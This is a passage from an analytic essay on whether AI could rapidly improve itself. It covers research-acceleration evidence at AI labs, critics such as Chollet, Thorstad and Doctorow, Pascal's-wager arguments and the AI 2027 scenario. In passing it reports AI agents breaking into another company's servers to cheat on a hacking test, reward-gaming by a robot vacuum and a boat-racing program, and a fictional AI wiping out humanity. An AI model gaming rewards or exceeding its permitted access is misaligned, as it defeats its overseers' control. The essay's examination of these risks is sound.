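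Laboratories can shorten the rounds somewhat by post-training an existing model further instead of starting again, and by using better methods to reach the same ability with less training. Some loops are already very short, since an agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But Ord expects an agent that only does this to run out of improvements soon, because the underlying model stays the same.

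### How far could software improve?

Every program has some limit to its efficiency, and r must fall below 1 before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before then, or about 20 to 53 doublings. If r stayed at 1.4, the first 20 doublings in the earlier example would take about five and a half years. The last ten of those would take only eight months, so a limit that high would come too late to prevent a takeoff.

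These limits are very hard to estimate, because nobody has seen software close to them. Practical ceilings could also be much lower. The best possible neural network might still be far worse than some other kind of program, and a laboratory may not have the data to train certain skills. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so with a fixed stock of chips, ability would level off even if the algorithms kept improving.

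A laboratory that doubles its efficiency, S, can run twice as many copies of the same researcher, but the copies are no smarter. Ord calls this growth a "labour explosion". He considers the standard model something of a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors smarter. However, unlimited compute might not help with skills that nobody can define a good training signal for. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in a few areas, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything at once.

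### The philosophical objections

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, rejected the idea in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular surroundings and problems, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. Like Cegłowski, he thought that most human ability lies outside the individual brain. A single person can't design a greater intelligence, so Chollet saw no reason to expect that a slightly smarter machine could.

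This argument applies less strongly to a laboratory running millions of AI researchers that have the same papers, code and computers as their human colleagues. The AI researchers also wouldn't need to be intelligent in every situation, because AI research is one kind of work. Chollet could reply that systems adapted to AI research might be good at little else, which is close to Cunningham and colleagues' narrow acceleration.

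Chollet's best argument was that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet exponentially growing resources have produced only steady progress. In the standard model, this is evidence that β is large. But discoveries have never increased the number of scientists in proportion, whereas a laboratory that makes its AI researchers twice as efficient can run twice as many.

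David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the claim of sustained acceleration is unusual enough to need very strong evidence, and that the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it. He also gave reasons to expect the opposite, including bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

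The chip example shows how steep diminishing returns can be, but it doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. Chip density doubled many times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is only a little over four doublings. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of research produces, and estimates for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold.

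Thorstad also pointed out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. Ord replied that the shape of such a curve depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises by the same amount every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither measure shows how much faster a better system would do AI research.

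Thorstad is right about the burden of proof for growth that continues through dozens of doublings, but a takeoff might need far fewer. Ten doublings would turn 20 million AI researchers into 20 billion, if the laboratory could find enough experiments for them to run.

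## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

AI companies publish many figures about AI's share in their own research, but few of these measure how much faster AI is improving, which is what a takeoff depends on. People often confuse four quantities:

- the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes;
- the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided;
- how much faster AI makes individual researchers;
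- how much faster AI makes overall progress.

The first can be close to 100% while the last is modest. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for everything else, such as choosing the experiment, waiting for a model to train and interpreting the results. If AI writes all the code ten times faster, the coding takes half a day and the project takes 5.5 days. AI has written 100% of the code, but the project goes only 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

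overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

Once AI makes part of the work ten times faster, using it for more of the work helps much more than speeding up that part further. The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. A researcher who starts a second project while the first model trains can gain more, if there are enough chips for both.

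### Code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

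The two figures suggest that much of Claude's code added to what people were already writing. If Anthropic now produces eight times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the old total. That is an upper limit on what people wrote, since Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the 20% includes lines that other programs generate.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for four years, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

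Code can also work without being good enough to use. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. By May 2026 many of Anthropic's employees thought Claude's code was about as good as a person's. But reviewing it had become a bottleneck, because Claude produced code faster than people could read it.

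### Tasks completed unaided

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. In OpenAI's data from the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

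A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", counted the tasks that agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

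OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they had learned what agents are bad at and kept those tasks for themselves, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers had instead started giving agents harder tasks.

Agents' success also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Very little of what agents produced in the September data was high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

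*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. None of the work was fully autonomous. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of all Anthropic's research rather than a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Anthropic has asked other companies to adopt a public method so that people can compare such figures.

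Outsiders can't repeat these measurements, but they can test the same models on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI ability.

### How much faster do researchers work?

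A randomised trial is the best way to find out, and METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to METR's summary, reproduced by the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted a reduction of 38% to 39%.

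The result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable. A follow-up by METR (2026) found that newer models probably do speed programmers up, but the method had become unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or did not submit the tasks where they most wanted AI's help. Losing those people and tasks probably made the study underestimate the benefit.

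The trial's lasting lesson is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, yet most later figures are people's own estimates. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In its review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed them.

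By October the estimates were higher still. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees who answered informal polls with emoji estimated, on average, that they were working 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company as a whole could have sped up much less. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster only doubles the overall speed.

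OpenAI more usefully asked researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute. A researcher who would give up 40% of the staff thinks 60 people with the agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, and some researchers may have assumed they could still use weaker agents. But people probably exaggerate less when they have to say what they would give up.

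### Is overall progress faster?

The most thorough attempt to answer this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

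Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions, such as about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

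The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview brought a single step up this spring and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He grants that someone who looked only at released models could argue for this. METR's team saw the scores but did not ask to try the unreleased models. I think a break in Anthropic's own trend is likely, but nobody outside the company can establish its size, and the evidence for a break across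 the industry is weaker.

### What caused the acceleration?

A company can speed up by hiring people or buying chips, so a faster pace would not show that AI was responsible. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

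If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI added about 0.8 times the old rate of progress. With the same share, AI added 0.24 times the old rate if progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 1.6 times the old rate if it was three times as fast. The 80% is also very uncertain, and Anthropic's employees didn't agree on it.

So far, AI seems to help mainly by making experiments faster to set up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

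### What can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could list what Anthropic removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims in the assessment, and readers have to take much of it on trust.

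Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, and outsiders usually get less access than this, but the redactions leave Anthropic in control of the evidence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

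In August, the public saw less detail than METR did about Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's published risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

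### Research with a fixed goal

AI's strongest results in research come from projects where somebody has already chosen the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Real training runs have not sped up nearly as much, because the test program has unusual room for improvement.

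In another project that April, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% when the stronger model did no better than its supervisor and 100% when it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Both projects had a fixed measure of success, so the agents could try a change, check the score and try again.

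### Choosing what to research

For many questions in AI safety, no automatic score can measure progress, so researchers have to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can make that judgement. Claude wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which researchers strongly preferred one proposal, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

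With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would score between 40% and 60% in about 95 of 100 tests, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts might also be wrong about which proposals are better.

Models do much better at a narrower kind of judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models chose experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. The same separate agent wrote the code for every model, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison between them. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

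TasteVal also shows that a break in trend can depend on the measure. The best models' performance has doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, compared with every 14 months before. There is no such break in their final scores, which have doubled about every 14.6 months. This may be because scores rise slowly near the end of a project, so a slightly better result can save a lot of computing.

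Anthropic's own test had similarly mixed results. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But for 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

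Other tests suggest that AI is better at designing a study than at choosing its subject. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the published research in broad direction, but their concrete approaches fell far short. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement, because a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would also count as a miss.

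Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research without learning to choose research directions, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions took 10% of the original time and AI did everything else almost instantly, research could go nearly ten times faster, given enough chips, but no more than ten times.

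## Is talk of takeoff a sales pitch or a Pascal's wager?

Much of the evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI and are preparing to sell shares. Some critics therefore dismiss warnings of a takeoff as advertising. Some also compare the warnings to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake justifies any sacrifice, however unlikely the outcome. Neither argument addresses how a takeoff would work. Doctorow has made both arguments alongside the horse-breeding analogy.

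### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's boasts. For years, for example, critics accused Facebook of controlling its users' minds, which is roughly what Facebook wanted advertisers to believe. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* extends the idea to fears that a general AI will launch nuclear weapons or turn everybody into paperclips.

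*Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (Doctorow, 2023) gives the example of a story about a drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, had told a conference that a simulated drone killed its operator because he kept calling off its attacks. No such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton later said he had been describing a thought experiment. Doctorow thought the story was attractive because a drone that can work out who is in its way is dangerous but also very clever. A general might want to buy one once the fault was fixed.

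Doctorow doesn't deny that machines can pursue a goal in harmful ways. He describes a programmer who rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for keeping its front sensor from hitting things. The robot learned to drive backwards into the furniture. OpenAI's boat-racing program had the same fault, and the possibility of such faults is one premise of the argument that a takeoff could end in extinction.

By June 2026 Doctorow was applying the idea of criti-hype to how AI companies court investors. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he imagines the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking the Gulf states for money that might otherwise rebuild a gas terminal. In this pitch, they say they are about to make God, and that anyone who doubts it should listen to their critics. He says executives always have to promise something bigger because investors value a growing company far more highly than one that has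 stopped growing.

That explains why companies exaggerate what AI can do, but it doesn't explain as well why they would say it might kill people. In the same interview, Doctorow says investors are betting on salesmen who can persuade bosses to replace their workers. A hospital manager might pay a lot for software that replaces staff, but is unlikely to pay more because its maker thinks it could end humanity.

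Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a hacking test. Following the computer scientist Cal Newport, Doctorow explains that a simple program prompted the model for a command, ran it, sent back the result along with everything that had happened so far, and repeated the process. The model's training data included records of hacking contests, which contain tricks such as passing messages through an insecure public message board. Its dramatic messages imitated the way hackers boast. Doctorow concludes that the model wasn't setting its own goals.

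This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought the machine had become conscious. But a program that repeatedly prompts a model for its next action is an agent, and this one got into another company's computers. A security team would have to deal with the break-in whether the agent had invented its methods or copied them from people. OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar incidents about a week apart, and both paused some of their tests, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

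### Believers and cynics

Newport doesn't accept the advertising theory. On a podcast in September, he argued that what AI executives have said and done over many years shows they are sincerely terrified of what they are building. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) replied that believers and cynics can sit in the same boardroom, with each group thinking it is using the other. The cynics use the believers' frightening story to sell software and shares.

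He cites Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, as evidence of the split. When some of its best customers began calling for a halt to AI development, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, started describing the chips as equipment for ordinary cloud software. Huang's example also shows that playing down the danger can be profitable, so if a financial interest were enough to refute a statement, it would refute his too.

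Doctorow's reply is plausible, since large companies employ all sorts of people, but it makes the theory hard to test. Any warning can be put down to a cynic's marketing or a believer's delusion, so no warning could count against the theory. If executives are lying, their warnings are no evidence of what they have seen. But if they are sincere, someone has to examine their reasons to find out whether they are right. They may still be wrong, especially if they spend all day with people who share their fears.

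### Warnings that cost something

The timing gives critics reason to be suspicious. The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation in the same week that one of its researchers resigned with a warning about human extinction.

The researcher was Jacob Coxon, aged 27, who worked on pre-training. On 8 September he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and that he said he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's value.

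Coxon gave up shares in a company that may be worth $2 trillion, which is good evidence that he meant it but much weaker evidence that he is right. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, though he was worried that competition would make it do so later. He also still had a financial interest in the industry, because he owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

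Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the researcher who quit, but kept his own job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. Criti-hype could explain that number, because it makes the product sound powerful. Criti-hype is a weaker explanation for his next remark, that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", because a company preparing to sell shares has no obvious reason to want that published.

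Others left over safety before Coxon did, including prominent staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI in recent years, according to Fortune. Researchers at other companies, particularly Google, have resigned too, but Mills notes that they had presumably already received their shares, so leaving cost them less. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also expects AI to become superhuman soon and to do terrible things if nobody controls it, according to Pluralistic.

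Few of these people are completely disinterested. Bengio runs Lawzero, an initiative to develop safe AI as a public good, and it presumably benefits when people take the danger seriously. Independent safety groups have a more awkward stake, because the success of the industry they investigate could pay for their future work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings.

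The resignations are also a small and unusual sample. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and those who stay because they think the danger is exaggerated get less public attention than those who resign.

The best evidence against the advertising theory is that people raised the possibility of extinction long before companies had chatbots to sell. Good did so in 1959 and Vinge in 1993, and neither had an AI company to promote. Companies may have found the idea useful since then.

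### How much a motive can show

Suppose a reader gives a dangerous takeoff a 5% chance and then hears AI executives warn about one. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how often executives would give it if there were no danger.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | The reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% |
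| 90% | 60% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

The profit motive belongs in the second column. If warnings pay so well that executives would give them whether or not the danger is real, the reader should ignore them and stay at 5%. The warnings would justify going below 5% only if executives warned more often when the danger isn't real, and a profit motive alone doesn't imply that.

Vinsel's idea is a good reason not to take the 5% from a company's chief executive. The reader still needs some other basis for the number, such as evidence on the returns to research or on how well AI systems do on open-ended work.

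### Doctorow's wager

In April 2026 Doctorow appeared on a panel in Montreal with Bengio and the writer Astra Taylor. Bengio argued several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow didn't object on stage, but afterwards he wrote on Pluralistic that the argument had struck him as a version of Pascal's wager.

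The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer who is wrong loses some worldly pleasures, a finite cost c. A believer who is right gains an eternity in heaven. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of believing is:

p × ∞ − c

In Pascal's wager, the expected value of believing in God is infinite for any probability above zero that God exists, so the evidence stops mattering. The usual reply is that the same calculation works for every other religion that promises eternal life, and a person can't follow all of them.

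Doctorow's own objection is "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike AI. Sam Altman says it will take another $2 trillion to $3 trillion, and Elon Musk wants to surround the sun with solar collectors. If none of that works, a believer can always say that the machine needed more money or energy.

This is a good objection to investors who keep paying because the prize would be so large, but it applies much less well to the precautions Bengio was asking for. People who insure their houses don't need to know when they have lost, and a year without a fire doesn't show that they wasted their money. Insurance should be judged by whether the premium is reasonable for the size of the risk.

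Whether precautions against takeoff are a Pascal's wager depends on how probable takeoff is, and Doctorow doesn't give a probability. He thinks improving today's methods won't lead to intelligence at all, as his horse-breeding analogy argues. If he is right, precautions against this route to superintelligence are a waste, but if he is wrong, they aren't a Pascal's wager just because he calls them one. The comparison depends on the analogy and adds very little to it.

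### When is a probability too small?

The blogger Ozy Brennan argues that the probabilities in the AI debate are nothing like those in Pascal's wager. Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, and they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth acting on anyway. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the proportion of Americans in prison, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

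Asking people in AI safety is a poor way to find the true figure, as Brennan partly acknowledges, because people who find the danger convincing are more likely to take such jobs. But the reply holds even if their figures are inaccurate, as long as the chance is well above the level where ordinary reasoning becomes unreliable.

Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold below which a probability might count as Pascalian. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are rarer than one in a million flights, yet people think it reasonable for pilots to practise for engine failure. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

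Joe Carlsmith breaks the path from advanced AI to catastrophe into six steps, and his own estimates for them multiply to about 5%. To reach the one-in-a-million threshold, a critic would have to be sceptical enough to give each step only a 10% chance, including the step that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems.

A critic can still object that these percentages are guesses. A reader commenting on Lewis's post argues that a probability is Pascalian more because it lacks solid support than because it is small. Astronomers have a record of past impacts, but there is no such record for takeoffs. Lewis agrees that this matters, but he would rather adjust the number than discard it. Even someone who distrusts Hubinger's 10% enough to divide it by a thousand gets one in 10,000, which is a hundred times Lewis's threshold.

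### Whose effort makes the difference?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Brennan's kind of answer isn't enough (*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, 2026). In a "Pascal's mugging", a stranger uses an enormous promise to talk somebody out of their money. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss for heaven if you hand over your wallet. The chance of hell is high, at 50%, but you should keep your wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

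The relevant probability is therefore the chance that an action prevents the disaster. The table is based on the assumptions that a law removes a tenth of the danger and that 10,000 people deserve equal credit for getting it passed.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the law prevents it | One person's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
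| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Brennan's reply works for the government in the first two rows. With a 1% danger to 8 billion people, the law would save 8 million lives on average. Even if it cost $1.4 trillion, the amount Doctorow says people have spent on building AI, it would cost $175,000 per life saved. Officials could compare that figure with the cost of saving lives in other ways, whereas Pascal's infinite reward would justify any sacrifice.

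Thornley's point matters more for a person choosing a career or a charity, whose share in the second row is below Lewis's threshold. But a single vote in an election with tens of millions of voters can also have less than a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and most people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Anyone who ignores every small risk separately will also end up ignoring some large ones. Lewis gives the example of crossing the road without looking both ways, which by his rough figures adds about eight in a million to the risk of serious injury each time. For someone who crosses once a day for 80 years, that adds up to about one in five.

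Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to be worth acting on, because nearly everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI laboratory. This is the weakest part of his argument. Being connected to powerful people through acquaintances doesn't mean they will listen, and millions of people with opposite opinions have the same connections.

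AI safety projects can also increase the danger, and people who work in the field disagree about which ones do, much as rival religions complicate Pascal's choice. If a project is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected benefit is zero, however high the stakes.

The comparison with Pascal's wager is fairest when applied to the argument that counts everyone who might ever live. In that argument, a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving a septillion future people saves 1,000 lives on average, so almost any project looks worthwhile. Both numbers are close to invented. But the case for precautions against a takeoff doesn't depend on them, because a 1% chance that everyone alive today dies amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

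Doctorow ended his post by offering Bengio a "side-bet". They would first work together on open, auditable public technology to free people from today's technology corporations. If a dangerous superintelligence still seemed to be coming after that, Doctorow would help fight it. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely superintelligence is to make this deal. But the order is a problem for people who expect a fast takeoff, because replacing the world's corporate software could take decades and they don't think they have that long.

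## What evidence would make a takeoff scenario credible?

Most people can't inspect an AI laboratory, so they have to judge a takeoff scenario by how its authors built it and what they did when it went wrong. Five questions help, and they apply just as well to someone who dismisses a takeoff:

1. Does the argument describe a mechanism, step by step?
2. Does it put numbers on the steps, with ranges?
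3. Does it include dated predictions of what should happen along the way?
4. Do its authors name a result that would refute it?
5. Have they checked their predictions and changed their minds when they were wrong?

A scenario that passes all five tests can still be false, but other people will be able to check whether it is, and will know roughly when they can do so.

### The story in AI 2027

The best-known takeoff scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes almost month by month how AI might develop over the following few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a good forecasting record. *Introducing AI 2027* recalls his earlier blog post about the years up to 2026, which later read like a slightly garbled history of what had happened. OpenAI hired him after that post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

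In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has clumsy AI agents in 2025 and uses better ones to automate much of its programming in early 2026. During 2027, its AI becomes better than any human programmer and then takes over the research. Each improvement speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the company slows down in time to get its systems under control. In the other, it races a Chinese rival, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity.

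AI 2027 passes the first test because it gives a mechanism, the feedback loop in AI research, and shows each stage of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for general AI, but each of them thought it would more likely than not come later. Both can be true because few years remained before 2027, while the possible later years stretch over decades and their probabilities add up. They added a note explaining this in November 2025, after many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction.

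Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses the drawback of including so much detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Specific claims are easier to examine than vague ones but less likely to be true. If a story has ten independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is only 35%. A wrong detail about China therefore doesn't refute the part about AI research.

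### The model behind the dates

To estimate when takeoff would happen, the AI 2027 team first estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Its *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that does the programming for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, though it need not choose which experiments to run. One method was to extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, to the length such a system would need.

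The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the last. If every doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 50 months and make the horizon about a thousand times longer. If the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 50 months.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the project's next model, from December 2025, on this point. That model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls this acceleration could move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters and predicts the date in the paper's title. A simpler model makes it easier to see which assumption produces the date, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

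FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the original forecast, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. One of its reasons was that companies might care more about commercial success than about the race to general AI.

*AI 2027* fares even worse in Ramez Naam's comparison with real research work, which found that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can handle. According to Naam, the scenario's task lengths at an 80% success rate were 111 times those measured inside OpenAI and 114 times those inside Google. The task length measured at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts.

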